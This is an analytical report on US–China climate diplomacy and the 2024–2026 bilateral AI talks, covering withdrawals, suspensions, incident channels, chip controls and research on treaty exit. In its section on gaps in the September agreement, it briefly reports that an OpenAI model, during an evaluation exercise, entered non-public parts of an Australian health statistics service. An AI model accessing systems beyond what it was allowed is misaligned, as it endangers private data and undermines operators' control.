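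The administration also targeted American states, suing Vermont and New York in May 2025 over laws that make large emitters pay towards the cost of adapting to climate change. Its lawyers argued, among other things, that the United States had made greenhouse gases a matter of federal foreign policy by joining the climate convention. Westrate points out that leaving the convention undercuts this claim. A government that makes this argument might also object to a state's climate agreements with Beijing, though the lawsuits don't concern cooperation with China.

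### China without an American partner

For decades, China's only meaningful deals with another country on cutting its emissions were with the United States, according to Mathiesen and Weise's *With US out of picture, EU tries to fill the climate void* (2025). In 2025 Beijing began working more closely with several European governments. It signed a climate memorandum and held a first climate dialogue with Britain (Carbon Brief's *China Briefing 26 June 2025* (2025)), and issued a joint statement with the EU at a July summit. A working group with France first met in Beijing on 20 May 2026 (French Foreign Ministry's *France-China Working Group on Addressing Climate and Environmental Challenges* (2026)).

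Xi announced China's 2035 target by video to a UN meeting on 24 September 2025, the day after Trump called climate change a "con job" at the General Assembly. China aims to cut net greenhouse gas emissions by 7–10% from their peak. It also aims to get more than 30% of its energy from non-fossil sources and to reach 3,600 gigawatts of wind and solar capacity, more than six times the 2020 level. Xi did not say how high the peak would be, so nobody can yet convert the percentage into tonnes.

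Wopke Hoekstra, the EU's climate commissioner, called China's efforts "clearly disappointing", while Liu defended them as "very ambitious" (Weise (2025), in *China's top envoy blasts EU climate goals and Trump's 'bad example'*). Some evidence since then suggests that Beijing promised less than it expects to do. In November 2026 the International Energy Agency projected that, under China's stated policies, its energy-related CO2 emissions would fall by 1.9 billion tonnes by 2035, or about 12% of all the greenhouse gases it emitted in 2025. The comparison with China's target is rough, because the target also covers other gases and forests.

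If the working group had still been meeting, it might have persuaded Beijing to commit to a larger emissions cut, but this is uncertain because the Sunnylands statement had left the size of the cut open. In *Climate Diplomacy with Chinese Dimensions*, Li Shuo expects outside diplomatic pressure to matter less in future than whether a country can combine economic growth with lower emissions.

At COP30 in Belém, Brazil, in November 2025, Liu called the American absence "terrible", but he also criticised the EU's targets. In the conference's decision, 194 countries agreed that the shift to a low-carbon economy was irreversible, according to UN Climate Change's *Step back from climate cooperation will hurt U.S. economy* (2026). The decision left out the roadmap away from fossil fuels that more than 80 of them had wanted. Li Shuo thinks poor relations between China and the EU limited the result.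 He urged the two to start modestly by working together to make COP31 go smoothly.

COP31, in Antalya, Türkiye, ended in November 2026 without a formal agreement. China had tried to salvage the talks, according to Carbon Brief's *China Briefing 26 November 2026* (2026). Its foreign ministry expressed "disappointment" at the outcome but saw no reason to lose faith in the multilateral process. Li Gao, who led the Chinese delegation, warned against "mutual recriminations". Nevitt (2026), in *COP31 and the U.S. Retreat from Global Climate Leadership*, had predicted that people would judge the conference mainly by who filled the gap the United States had left. Chinese clean-technology companies, which had a large presence there, did so to some extent, but the Chinese delegation could not get the other governments to agree.

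In January 2026, Biniaz warned that the remaining countries might find agreement harder without the United States, which had often acted as a broker. At COP28, Xie credited joint proposals by China and the United States with breaking a deadlock, but at COP31 in Antalya, China had no American counterpart to draft them with. The failure of COP31 is consistent with Biniaz's warning but is weak evidence for it, because COP30 reached a decision without the United States, and the Copenhagen conference of 2009 failed to adopt its main accord even though Obama negotiated in person.

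### Two summits without climate

Xi and Trump met twice in the autumn of 2026, during Xi's state visit to the United States in September and at the Asia-Pacific Economic Cooperation (APEC) summit in Shenzhen in November. At the September summit they agreed to hold talks on AI, but climate was not on the agenda. Belinda Schäpe, now at the Centre for Research on Energy and Clean Air, told Carbon Brief that Xi had not raised climate in the United States. She took this as a sign that China was looking for partners elsewhere.

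The two presidents did agree that China will buy 10 million tonnes of American coal a year in 2027 and 2028, about 2% of its annual coal imports, according to Carbon Brief's *China Briefing 1 October 2026* (2026). Bloomberg called this the summit's "most specific pledge". The effect on emissions may be small, because American coal could replace coal from other countries.

On 19 November, a day before COP31 was due to close, Xi, Trump and Vladimir Putin met in Shenzhen and agreed to produce and supply more refined oil products. Their declaration has no figures or dates, and analysts doubted that China would act on it at once. Xi had opened the wider summit by calling for a "green and low-carbon transition", so he was still willing to promote climate action in front of other leaders.

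Wang Yi had told Kerry in 2021 and again in 2023 that climate cooperation depended on the general state of relations. In 2022 and 2023 a meeting of the presidents was enough to restart cooperation, because both governments wanted to talk about climate. By late 2026 the presidents were meeting and making deals again, but Trump opposed climate policy itself, and Xi had little to gain by pressing him on it.

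Even a president who wanted to resume the talks would face a harder negotiation than Biden did. Li Shuo recommends preparing now for a future channel, and he expects Beijing to begin by asking about trade. China supplies roughly 80% of the world's solar equipment and more than 70% of its batteries and electric vehicles, and the United States has put up barriers against these products. Beijing will want to know where the United States plans to get its solar panels and batteries, and Li thinks the talks could stall if Washington has no credible answer.

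## US–China talks on AI, 2023 to 2026

Biden and Xi agreed at their summit near San Francisco in November 2023 that their governments should talk about the risks of AI. At the same summit, they welcomed the Sunnylands climate statement. Officials met once to discuss AI under Biden, then not again for 28 months. They resumed talks in 2026 under Trump, who never revived the climate channel.

The two countries were rivals in AI well before they began to discuss it. Training and running large models takes many specialised chips, and the United States has restricted sales of the best ones to China since October 2022. It tightened the restrictions in October 2023, four weeks before Biden and Xi agreed to the talks.

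### One meeting in Geneva

US and Chinese officials met in Geneva on 14 May 2024. The chairs were Yang Tao, head of the Chinese foreign ministry's department for North America and Oceania, Seth Center of the State Department and Tarun Chhabra of the National Security Council, according to China's account, as reported by Geopolitechs, a newsletter on Chinese technology policy. The Americans raised the misuse of AI, including by China, and the Chinese objected to US chip controls. *Talks open window for cooperation* (Xu and Yang, 2024) reported that both sides called the meeting constructive, but they issued no joint statement and did not agree on any project or rules.

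The two delegations also seem to have come for different reasons. Geopolitechs' *China Announces New U.S.-China AI Dialogue After Trump Visit* notes that diplomats who handle relations with America led the Chinese side, and the agencies that regulate AI supported them. Beijing appeared to treat the dialogue partly as a way to steady the whole relationship, as it had treated the climate dialogues. Washington sent security and technology officials and wanted a specialised channel for managing risk. If a channel exists mainly to steady relations, a government that wants to show displeasure has an obvious reason to close it, as China did with the climate talks in 2022.

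The two countries also disagreed about global rules. China wanted the United Nations to have the central role in governing AI. The United States did not endorse that, and preferred to talk about building "global consensus" rather than about rules or standards.

The two governments later agreed to hold a second round, but they had not done so when Biden left office.

### The statement on nuclear weapons

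Biden and Xi met for the last time as presidents in Lima, Peru, in November 2024. The White House announced that both had affirmed the need for humans to control decisions on using nuclear weapons. According to Geopolitechs, this was the first time the two countries had agreed at that level that AI should not make such decisions by itself.

Four months earlier, China had suspended nuclear arms talks because of US arms sales to Taiwan. So Beijing was willing to endorse a principle about nuclear weapons while refusing to discuss its own arsenal. The principle was much easier to accept than talks because China did not have to reveal anything, and neither government had to give up a plan, since neither had said it meant to let a machine decide on a nuclear strike.

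The two governments published the Lima statement in their separate accounts of the meeting, although *U.S.-China AI Cooperation Under Trump 2.0* (Werbach, 2025) describes it as a signed agreement. The statement has no means of verification. After the earlier Geneva meeting, China-US Focus had judged that a formal AI treaty was unlikely soon and that parallel statements would be hard to check or enforce.

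The statement also leaves room for AI in nuclear systems. A country could use AI to detect an incoming attack and recommend a response, and still maintain that a human had made the decision. Sun (2026), in *How China and the U.S. Can Expand Artificial Intelligence Cooperation*, calls the statement "a clear red line" but considers a complete ban on AI in nuclear command and communications systems unrealistic.

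### The change of government in 2025

On 20 January 2025, the day he ordered the second US exit from the Paris Agreement, Trump revoked Biden's October 2023 executive order on AI. The order had required developers of the most powerful models to give the US government their safety test results. It was domestic policy, and revoking it did not end the talks with China. Those talks rested only on an understanding between the US and Chinese presidents, so they could end without any legal step. As with the climate working group, neither government announced an end to the AI dialogue or scheduled another meeting.

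The change of president only partly explains why there was no second round of talks. Eight months had already passed without one when Trump took office, though his administration was also less interested in holding one. Geopolitechs reports that many people expected Washington to restart talks on AI safety but that it remained lukewarm, and that the two sides mostly negotiated over chips and computing power instead.

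Werbach traces the difference to how each administration saw the competition. Biden's officials thought the United States could lead in AI without the race ever ending, so managing shared dangers made sense. Trump's officials thought the race would have a winner. In the summer of 2025 they published an AI Action Plan subtitled "Winning the Race". They also rolled back AI governance at home and attacked attempts to coordinate it abroad. In September 2025 Michael Kratsios, Trump's science adviser, told the UN Security Council that the United States rejected centralised control and global governance of AI.

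But the administration kept some of the government's AI safety work, narrowing it to cybersecurity and alignment (making AI systems do what their developers intend), where a failure could threaten national security. In November 2025, Werbach identified the safety of the most advanced models as the one area for cooperation with China that had survived the change of government, and later events supported this view.

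Trump and Xi met in Busan, South Korea, on 30 October 2025, mainly to calm a trade war. The White House fact sheet begins with commitments on fentanyl, rare earths, Chinese retaliation against American chip companies and access to China's market. Sun reports that both sides also said they would continue to cooperate on AI, and he takes this as a sign that either American party would see the need for it. That reading seems too optimistic, because the two governments held no AI talks for almost eleven months afterwards.

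### Talks resume in 2026

Trump visited Beijing in May 2026. On 19 May a Chinese foreign ministry spokesman, Guo Jiakun, announced that the two presidents had agreed that their governments would hold a dialogue on AI, according to Xinhua's *China, U.S. agree on intergovernmental dialogue on AI* (2026). The White House made no formal announcement at that point. Trump told Fox News that it was hard to agree on guardrails "when we are competing with each other", but added that he wanted some.

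Scott Bessent, the treasury secretary, was more definite, telling CNBC that the two countries would set up a protocol on best practices to keep non-state groups from getting the most powerful models. He also described a sudden jump in ability with Mythos, a model from the American company Anthropic, and expected similar jumps from OpenAI and Google. On AI, unlike climate, at least some of Trump's senior officials saw a danger they wanted to discuss.

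Asia Times (2026) reported in July that Chinese state media and commentators thought Washington wanted talks because it feared falling behind. They pointed to the AI partnerships China had just formed with 28 countries, and expected more American controls whatever the talks produced.

Chinese specialists had modest hopes. One at Tsinghua University, quoted in the newsletter AI Safety in China, called a sweeping framework "unrealistic". She recommended exchanges on how to test models, exercises simulating AI accidents, shared terminology and a way to communicate about incidents.

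The talks resumed in New York on 20 September, four days before Trump was due to receive Xi in Washington. Vice-Premier He Lifeng met Bessent and Jamieson Greer, the US trade representative, for economic negotiations, and they also discussed AI (Xinhua, *Chinese, US teams hold dialogues on AI related issues*, 2026). Bessent called the meeting "very successful" (CNA, *US Treasury chief says meeting with China on trade, AI 'very successful'*, 2026). China's commerce ministry described it as the first AI dialogue under the two countries' trade consultations (Global Times, *China, US hold first dialogue on AI, to maintain close communication*, 2026).

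The AI talks moved from diplomats and security officials in 2024 to trade negotiators in 2026. That could protect them, because trade was the one large subject that China left off its list of countermeasures in 2022. But the same people now negotiate over tariffs, rare earths and AI, which makes it easier for either side to offer concessions on one in exchange for gains on another.

### The September agreement in two versions

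Each government published its own account of the Washington summit, the White House late on 25 September and China the next day. ChinaTechNews' *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes the AI passages from both:

| | White House | Chinese government |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Name of the talks | U.S.-China Super Intelligence (SI) Dialogue | China-U.S. AI Dialogue |
| Purpose | To exchange views on the risks and benefits of SI | To exchange views on the risks and benefits of AI |
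| Next exchange | "by November 2026" | "in November 2026" |
| Incidents | A bilateral communication channel for SI incidents | A bilateral communication channel for AI incidents |

The two versions nearly match, apart from the name. Trump dislikes the term "artificial intelligence" and had proposed "super intelligence" instead. The White House said both leaders had agreed to use the new term, according to CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* (2026). But the Chinese version does not use it, and neither did *Urgent* (2026), the first report of the deal by the state news agency Xinhua.

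The naming could cause confusion. Researchers normally use "superintelligence" for systems far more capable than people, so the American version would sound like an agreement about future machines, but Trump uses the word for AI in general. An official deciding whether a fault in an ordinary commercial model counts as an "SI incident" would need to know which meaning applies.

The leaders also agreed that their armed forces would sign a memorandum on crisis communications, and extended a trade truce by two months (ABC News' *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety* (2026)). Wang Zichen, of a Beijing think tank, told the Associated Press that the emphasis on working-level contacts looked like an attempt to make stability less dependent on the two leaders.

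Three days after the summit, a reporter asked Guo whether the new dialogue would be enough to govern AI worldwide. He replied that the UN should be the main channel and called the dialogue "integral to" a constructive relationship with the United States (Xinhua, *China is willing to maintain exchanges with U.S. through inter-governmental dialogue*, 2026). His tone was much friendlier than Wang Yi's when Wang warned Kerry about an oasis in a desert, but Guo too treated the talks as part of the wider relationship.

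### What the agreement leaves out

Neither government has said which incidents would call for an alert or what information it would send. Berkowitz (2026) noted this in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*, the day after the White House released its account. Seven weeks later, EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026) found the same gaps. The public statements still did not specify who would staff the channel or what either side should do after receiving a warning.

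A recent case shows why a threshold would be hard to set. In June 2026, during an internal training and evaluation exercise, an OpenAI model entered non-public parts of an Australian health statistics service. OpenAI said it had no evidence that the model had reached individual patients' records. If an American model did this to a Chinese government system, Washington would have to decide for itself under the September agreement whether to tell Beijing, how soon and in how much detail. An early warning might prevent a misunderstanding, but it would also reveal a company's mistake and perhaps what its model can do.

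Christopher LaRoche argued in the *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists* that without shared criteria for giving notice and a shared idea of how to respond, one side could still mistake a technical accident for an attack. Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution, a Washington think tank, thought the two governments could begin by exchanging non-sensitive technical information, though distrust might prevent even that.

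Godek and Elmgren, in *Establishing a U.S.-China AI Risk and Incident Dialogue*, propose a standing body modelled partly on the maritime safety meetings held under the Military Maritime Consultative Agreement. They argue that the two countries can keep such a dialogue going if it meets regularly, has a narrow scope and is useful to both. However, China cancelled the maritime meetings in August 2022. Biden and Xi agreed to resume them 15 months later, and officials did not meet until April 2024. Regular meetings did not prevent this break, though they may help a channel recover from one.

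The September agreement also does not limit what either country may build. It does not cap the size or ability of models, require anyone to test them, or commit the two governments to mutual restraint, where each side holds back only as long as the other does. It falls short even of the parallel action Obama and Xi announced in 2014, because neither side published a plan for what it would do at home. Werbach suggests that limits would be difficult partly because many of the most dangerous uses of advanced AI, such as finding unknown weaknesses in software, also have military or intelligence value. He doubts that either government would give them up.

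### November 2026

On 8 October a reporter asked China's foreign ministry when the dialogue would first meet and whether senior officials would attend. The spokeswoman, Mao Ning, told him to ask the Chinese department in charge, according to *中美人工智能对话机制首次会议将何时举行？* from the Chinese financial news service 华尔街见闻. Her answer suggests that the foreign ministry, which had led the Geneva talks, was not running this dialogue.

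Bessent gave the fullest public account of American aims in a speech in New York on 10 November. He said the leaders' coming meeting in Shenzhen would advance the new dialogue. He expected the two sides to exchange best practices for testing advanced models before release and for keeping humans in charge of the technology, and said either government would be able to alert the other directly to a serious incident. He added that the two countries "should harbor no illusions" about their differences (The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026)).

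His agenda went further than anything Trump had endorsed in public. At the September summit that produced the alert channel, Trump had said he was reluctant to add new guardrails because he wanted to preserve American leadership. EconoTimes noted that China's public summary of the agreement did not mention testing before release or human authority either. Sharing test methods was therefore an American expectation at this stage, voiced by only part of the American government.

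Trump and Xi met for an hour in Shenzhen on 19 November, during the APEC summit. Trump told Xi that they would never have a problem "as long as you and I are in charge" (Ng, 2026, *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger*). That assurance depends on both men staying in office, and Trump's term ends in January 2029.

The next day Bessent told CNBC that the two presidents had agreed to keep humans involved in military decisions that use AI. AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026) quotes him referring first to "any military decisions", then to "major military actions", and finally saying that nobody should launch a major military operation without human involvement. The first wording would rule out a drone that selects and attacks a single target by itself, but the last would allow it, because one strike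 is not a major operation.

Even the narrowest version covers more than the Lima statement, which concerned only nuclear weapons. But this is Bessent's description in a television interview. It does not show what Xi accepted, and it includes no way for either side to check what the other does.

It is unclear whether the dialogue met in November. As of 17 November, the two governments had not announced a date. Two days later China's commerce ministry disclosed that another new body, a Board of Trade for agreeing tariff cuts, had held its first meeting by video on 13 November. Neither government seems to have made a similar announcement about AI. Officials may have met quietly, or the governments may have counted the presidents' meeting as the promised exchange, but a delay seems the most likely explanation. A delay would not mean much yet, because the climate working group agreed in Glasgow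 in 2021 was supposed to meet within eight months and took 26.

### Chip controls alongside the talks

A US rule tightening chip controls took effect on 19 November, the day Trump and Xi met at the Shenzhen summit. Chinese AI companies had been renting advanced Nvidia chips that they could not import, using data centres outside China. The rule requires a licence for advanced chips in data centres that supply significant computing power to Chinese companies, as the law firm Morrison Foerster explains in *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access...* (November 2026).

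Restricting access to rented computing power could hurt Chinese developers more than another ban on chip sales would. Bessent said the most advanced chip China could still buy under licence was Nvidia's H200, and that Chinese companies had ordered few of them because they were trying to build up their own supply. Rented computing power was harder to replace. *US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development* (The Business Times, November 2026) cited unnamed sources who said that Moonshot, a leading Chinese AI company, expected the time between major releases to double to a year or more if it lost this access completely.

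The United States had also just signed an agreement on AI supply chains with nine other countries. On 16 November a reporter asked Mao whether the agreement would affect the presidents' meeting. She criticised "closed and exclusive small circles" in AI but did not threaten the meeting, and said the two sides were in contact about it (曾 (2026), in *外交部：关于中美元首会晤双方保持着沟通*).

Beijing has so far answered chip controls mostly with economic measures. In December 2024, two weeks after the Lima statement on nuclear weapons, the Biden administration announced another large round of chip restrictions. The next day China banned exports of gallium and germanium, two metals used in making chips, to the United States, but it did not disown the statement. In November 2026 Xi went ahead with the Shenzhen meeting despite the new rule.

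This is weak evidence that the AI talks can survive disputes over chips. China had no scheduled AI meeting to cancel in December 2024, and in November 2026 Xi was hosting a summit that he wanted to go well. China has also complained about chip controls in the AI talks since the first meeting in Geneva, so the dispute is already part of those talks.

American domestic politics adds to the pressure. Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, resigned in mid-November over a relationship with a woman whom US security services reportedly suspected of working for Chinese intelligence. China's foreign ministry called the spying accusations groundless, and Bessent said Trump and Xi did not discuss the matter. But the case exposed a disagreement between the Treasury and the Commerce Department over how strict the chip rules should be. In early December, Congress was considering stricter controls as part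 of the annual defence bill, according to The Washington Sun's *Lawmakers Look for Trump's Approval to Move on Stricter AI Chip Export Controls* (December 2026). Trump can influence that bill and could veto it, so he has more power over it than Biden had over Pelosi's visit to Taiwan.

As of 5 December, Trump and Xi's fourth meeting of the year was planned for the middle of the month, at the G20 summit in Miami. They are likely to spend much of it on tariffs. The trade truce expires on 10 January 2027, and the promised tariff cuts on about $30 billion of goods in each direction still need final approval. If Trump and Xi don't extend the truce, Bessent and He Lifeng will have to deal with a new tariff dispute before they can do much about AI.

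## What interrupted cooperation and what continued

Since 2017, two changes of US president and one dispute over Taiwan have each halted climate cooperation between the United States and China. Another dispute over Taiwan stopped their nuclear talks.

| | US withdrawal, 2017 | China's climate suspension, 2022 | China's nuclear suspension, 2024 | US withdrawal, 2025 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
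| Trigger | New president | Pelosi's visit to Taiwan | US arms sales to Taiwan | New president |
| Who acted | Trump | China's foreign ministry | China's foreign ministry | Trump |
| Legal form | Formal exit from the Paris Agreement; talks with China lapsed | Announcement | Announcement | Formal exit from the Paris Agreement, then notice to leave the climate convention; talks with China lapsed |
| Notice given | 41 months from announcement to Paris exit; none for the talks | None | None | 12 months from order to Paris exit; none for the talks |
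| Length of the gap | 107 days outside the Paris Agreement; 51 months without climate talks | 3 months until the Bali summit, 11 until Kerry's visit | 28 months so far | 10 months outside the Paris Agreement and 22 without climate talks so far |
| What ended it | Biden's inauguration | Biden and Xi's meeting in Bali | Not over, though talks on nuclear risk are planned | Not over |
| What continued | US membership until November 2020, some energy programmes, California's agreements | UN negotiations, e-mails between the envoys, trade | Military channels | China's own targets, its work with California and with universities |

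Trump promised to leave the Paris Agreement before both of his election wins, so each time other governments knew what to expect about ten weeks before he took office. The treaty's exit rule then gave them more time, but the talks with China had no such rule and lapsed without notice.

China suspended climate cooperation in August 2022, three days after Pelosi landed in Taipei. Beijing had warned for weeks that it would respond to a visit, but it had not said that the response would affect climate cooperation. The nuclear suspension came four weeks after the latest arms package and seven months after the first. Not every dispute leads to a break, and in 2023 the climate channel stayed open through both the balloon incident and McCarthy's meeting with Taiwan's president. A government dealing with Beijing can therefore expect an interruption at some point but cannot predict when, whereas the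 dates of American elections are known decades ahead.

The two kinds of interruption also end differently. One summit reopened the climate talks in 2022, but several summits in 2026 did not. Only another election has reversed an American withdrawal so far, so such a gap is likely to last at least four years.

California's climate cooperation with China has continued through these interruptions, under several governors and presidents. Wang and Bland trace it to Arnold Schwarzenegger, who was governor from 2003 to 2011, and call it a consistent success. Gavin Newsom, a later governor, met Xi in 2023 and agreed on a declaration to expand it. The state's programmes have probably lasted because they are useful to both sides and too small to be worth attacking.

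### How much of the time cooperation was working

There are 3,607 days between 20 January 2017 and 6 December 2026. The United States was outside the Paris Agreement for 107 of them in 2020 and 2021, and for another 313 since 27 January 2026. Its share of time as a party is therefore:

*(3,607 − 107 − 313) / 3,607 = 3,187 / 3,607 = 88%*

This figure makes the record look better than it was, because for 1,624 of those 3,187 days the United States was still a party but had announced that it was leaving. Excluding those days leaves 1,563, or 43% of the period.

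A government climate channel was working for less time still. One stretch runs from Kerry's meeting with Xie in Shanghai on 15 April 2021 to China's suspension on 5 August 2022, which is 477 days. The other runs from Kerry's arrival in Beijing on 16 July 2023 to Trump's second inauguration on 20 January 2025, which is 554 days:

*(477 + 554) / 3,607 = 1,031 / 3,607 = 29%*

The choice of dates matters here, because governments do not record when a channel is "working". Stricter and looser definitions give quite different results:

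| What counts as a working channel | Days | Share of the period |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Only the joint working group, from its first meeting in January 2024 | 374 | 10% |
| The two stretches above | 1,031 | 29% |
| The same, plus the months after the Bali summit, when formal talks were allowed again | 1,275 | 35% |
| The same, plus the private e-mails during the suspension | 1,376 | 38% |
| The same, plus 2017, when some joint energy programmes still met | 1,721 | 48% |

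The last two rows are a generous count of cooperation, because the envoys exchanged few e-mails and the 2017 programmes were mostly about energy. The total is below half even with those rows included.

Changes of president in Washington interrupted US–China climate talks for far longer than China's suspension after Pelosi's visit, although the latter is the best-known interruption. On the 29% measure, the two governments had no working channel for 2,576 days. Of these, 2,231 (87%) followed a change of president and 345 (13%) followed China's suspension. If the Bali summit counts as the end of the suspension, China's share falls to 4%.

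That split probably overstates Washington's responsibility. Beijing did not press for climate talks in 2017, and the trade war that began in 2018 might have ended the talks even under another president. The split also depends on who won three US elections. If Trump had lost in 2016 and 2024, China's suspension might have been the only long gap in cooperation.

### Whether the interruptions changed emissions

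Two days after China suspended the climate talks, the US Senate approved hundreds of billions of dollars for climate and clean energy, as The Japan Times noted. The bill, the Inflation Reduction Act, passed the Senate by 51 votes to 50 and became the largest climate law the United States had ever passed. Nothing in it depended on Chinese cooperation. Competition with China was one of the main arguments for it, according to SIPRI, so the rivalry that made the talks fragile also helped the law to pass. In July 2025, six months after the change of government that ended the talks, Congress cut back many of the law's tax credits. The talks had little to do with either of these large shifts in US climate policy.

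The first Trump term gives similar evidence. The Clean Power Plan never took effect, but American power stations met its 2030 target in 2019, mainly because cheap gas and renewables replaced coal.

Clean energy kept growing in China after the talks lapsed in January 2025. The International Energy Agency projects in its 2026 outlook, according to Carbon Brief, that China's wind and solar output will grow more than twice as much between 2025 and 2035 as it did in the previous decade. The agency also expects China's total energy demand to level off by 2035. Bloomberg found in November 2026 that wind and solar power were already displacing fossil fuels in China's electricity system.

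This supports the view that the talks made little difference because each government cuts emissions for its own reasons, such as air quality, energy security and industrial advantage. China's official version of this view is Xi's insistence that China alone decides the pace of its cuts.

Others think the talks shaped what the two countries promised and what the rest of the world could agree on. The Japan Times called the dialogue "pivotal" in securing the Paris Agreement and credited it with building momentum on methane at COP26. Wang and Bland argue that the joint statements of 2014 and 2015 pushed China to strengthen its national target and accept rules on transparency. They think stronger policy in either country makes it easier for the other to do more, but that the reverse can also happen, since each side uses the other's failures as a reason for doubt. SIPRI reports, for example, that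 some Republicans in Washington argue against climate spending on the grounds that China is not doing enough.

The two views concern different things, so they are easier to reconcile than they look. Emissions over the next year or two depend mostly on existing power stations, factories and cars, which no working group can change quickly. Talks shape targets and treaty texts, which affect emissions much later, if at all. An eleven-month interruption would therefore barely change emissions, even if the talks were important.

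The possible long-term loss is also hard to see in the data. China emitted about 16 billion tonnes of greenhouse gases in 2025. If continued talks had persuaded Beijing to add one percentage point to its 2035 target, and China met that target, its emissions would be roughly 160 million tonnes a year lower. That is a little more than the Netherlands emits, but only about 0.3% of the world total, and normal fluctuations in China's economy would hide it. The International Energy Agency also expects China to exceed its current target, so a tougher one might not have changed emissions.

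Keeping a channel open did not guarantee results either. Biden promised to raise American climate finance for developing countries to $11.4 billion a year by 2024, but by the autumn of 2023 Congress had approved $1 billion. China had delivered only a small fraction of the $3.1 billion it promised in 2015 for a similar fund. SIPRI thinks that both cooperation and competition for influence could bring in more money. It cites as a sign of competition the 46 climate memoranda China had signed with 39 developing countries by June 2023. Signing a memorandum requires little commitment, though, and the shortfalls suggest that neither rivalry nor talks had yet produced much money.

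The interruptions therefore probably had little effect on either country's emissions while they lasted. They may have led to weaker targets, but there isn't enough evidence to tell.

### What research on leadership change predicts

Political scientists have studied for decades whether countries keep their commitments when their leaders change. Their best-known results gave no reason to expect the American record on climate.

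Leeds, Mattes and Vogel (2009), in *Interests, Institutions, and the Reliability of International Commitments*, examined whether countries in bilateral military alliances between 1919 and 2001 ended them ahead of schedule after a new leader came to power who relied on different domestic groups than the previous one. Such a change was associated with more early endings in nondemocracies but had no effect on the probability of an early ending in democracies.

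*Domestic Interests, Democracy, and Foreign Policy Change* (Leeds and Mattes, 2022) applies the same approach to UN votes, economic sanctions and trade as well. The data cover countries with more than half a million people from 1919 to 2018. Democracies were at least as steady as nondemocracies on alliances, votes and sanctions. On trade, democracies were no steadier than nondemocracies, and both tended to change policy when a leader with different supporters took over.

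Mattes (2023), in *Book Talk*, gives two reasons why democracies are usually steadier. Their leaders need the support of a large part of the population, so one leader's supporters overlap with the next's. When a new leader does want a sharp change, legislatures, courts and officials can slow or stop it. A South African court, for example, ruled that the government could not leave the International Criminal Court without parliament's approval, and the country is still a member. Trump complained about NATO throughout his first term, but Congress voted overwhelmingly in support of the alliance and the United States stayed in.

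Neither of these brakes worked well for the Paris Agreement. Congress did not vote on Obama's decision to join or Trump's decision to leave. The two parties' supporters also disagree strongly about climate policy. Trade also divides interests at home sharply, and on trade democracies are no steadier than other countries. The American withdrawals therefore contradict the general finding less than they seem to, because the reasons behind that finding were weakest in this case.

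Myrick (2026), in *Five Questions on Polarization and International Politics*, argues that such cases are becoming more common. As Democrats and Republicans move apart, presidents rely more on executive agreements and non-binding commitments because they can't get the Senate votes for a treaty. Those agreements are easier to leave, and voters are less likely to punish a president who leaves one, because many judge a policy by who adopts it. Before the 2024 election, Myrick asked 4,000 Americans about imaginary crises, telling half that Kamala Harris was president and half that Donald Trump was. People tended to approve of a response when their own party's president made it and to disapprove of the same response from the other party's president.

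In early 2022, Leeds said that Trump's changes and Brexit might turn out to be exceptions to a century of stability, according to Rice University's *New Rice book*. A second withdrawal from the same agreement makes it harder to see the changes in climate policy as exceptions. Mattes had already warned that polarization could end this stability, especially if parties made undoing each other's work a goal in itself.

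The findings on nondemocracies can't be tested on China in this period. They concern what happens when a leader with different supporters takes over, and Xi has led the country throughout. Both times China suspended talks, the same government had agreed to them.

### How unusual the withdrawals were

Countries rarely leave international organisations. *Why do Countries Walk Away from International Organizations?* (von Borzyskowski and Vabulas, 2026) counts 387 withdrawals between 1914 and 2022, across 198 countries and 534 organisations. That is three or four a year worldwide, or about two per country in more than a century. The rate has not risen. Countries threaten to leave much more often than they actually leave, and about 90% of threats do not lead to withdrawal.

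The United States is far from typical by those standards, having left the Paris Agreement twice in under six years. The comparison is loose, because the data cover organisations with a secretariat and the Paris Agreement uses the climate convention's. *Principled and Pragmatic Exit*, a broader study of treaties registered with the UN from 1919 to 2019, finds more than 4,800 withdrawals. Countries left environmental, economic and labour treaties more often than security agreements. Some of the countries that left most often, such as Canada and Sweden, were also among the most involved in international cooperation, so leaving a treaty does not by itself show that a country has turned against cooperation in general.

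About half of the countries that leave an organisation later return. The first US withdrawal from the Paris Agreement fits this pattern, though the return was unusually quick. The United States left UNESCO under Ronald Reagan and came back after about 20 years, then left again in 2018 and returned five years later. The United States is due to leave for a third time on 31 December 2026.

Von Borzyskowski and Vabulas explain most withdrawals as bargaining. A country that wants different policies from the other members, and whose power is declining relative to theirs, threatens to leave because it has failed to get its way as a member. For example, in 2018 Trump threatened to leave the Universal Postal Union, which sets the rules for international mail, over costs that he thought favoured China. He won better terms and dropped the threat before the waiting period ended.

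Trump also asked for better terms when he announced the first Paris withdrawal, but nobody renegotiated, even though the waiting period was much longer than the postal union's. The other members had little to offer him because he could already lower the American climate target himself, whereas the postal union could change what the United States paid. In 2025 he did not seriously try to bargain. The theory therefore partly fits the first withdrawal and hardly fits the second at all, though it correctly describes the United States as a member whose preferences had moved away from those of the others.

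One country's exit does not usually lead others to leave, but the risk is higher when that country is powerful. After Britain left the UN Industrial Development Organization in 2012, eight other states left within five years. No country has followed the United States out of the Paris Agreement. *When do member state withdrawals lead to the death of international organizations?* (von Borzyskowski and Vabulas, 2024) finds no general link between withdrawals and an organisation's collapse. The exit of an economically powerful member seems to help an organisation survive, while the exit of a founding member seems to hurt its chances. The United States was both, so these findings give a mixed forecast for the Paris Agreement.

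### What leaving does to later cooperation

*Exit from International Organizations* (von Borzyskowski and Vabulas, 2025) finds that when a country leaves an international organization, firms that assess political risk are more likely to downgrade it, and it is less likely to win a temporary seat on the UN Security Council. The second penalty does not apply to the United States or China, which both have permanent seats.

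*Damaged Relations* (Schmidt 2023) gives the most precise estimate of the damage. Between 1945 and 2010, states ratified multilateral treaties 74,255 times and left them unilaterally 572 times. For the 222 cases in which a state was the first to leave a treaty, Schmidt compared the treaty's members with non-members before and after the exit. The difference between the changes in the two groups gives the effect of the exit, provided that both groups would have followed the same trend without it.

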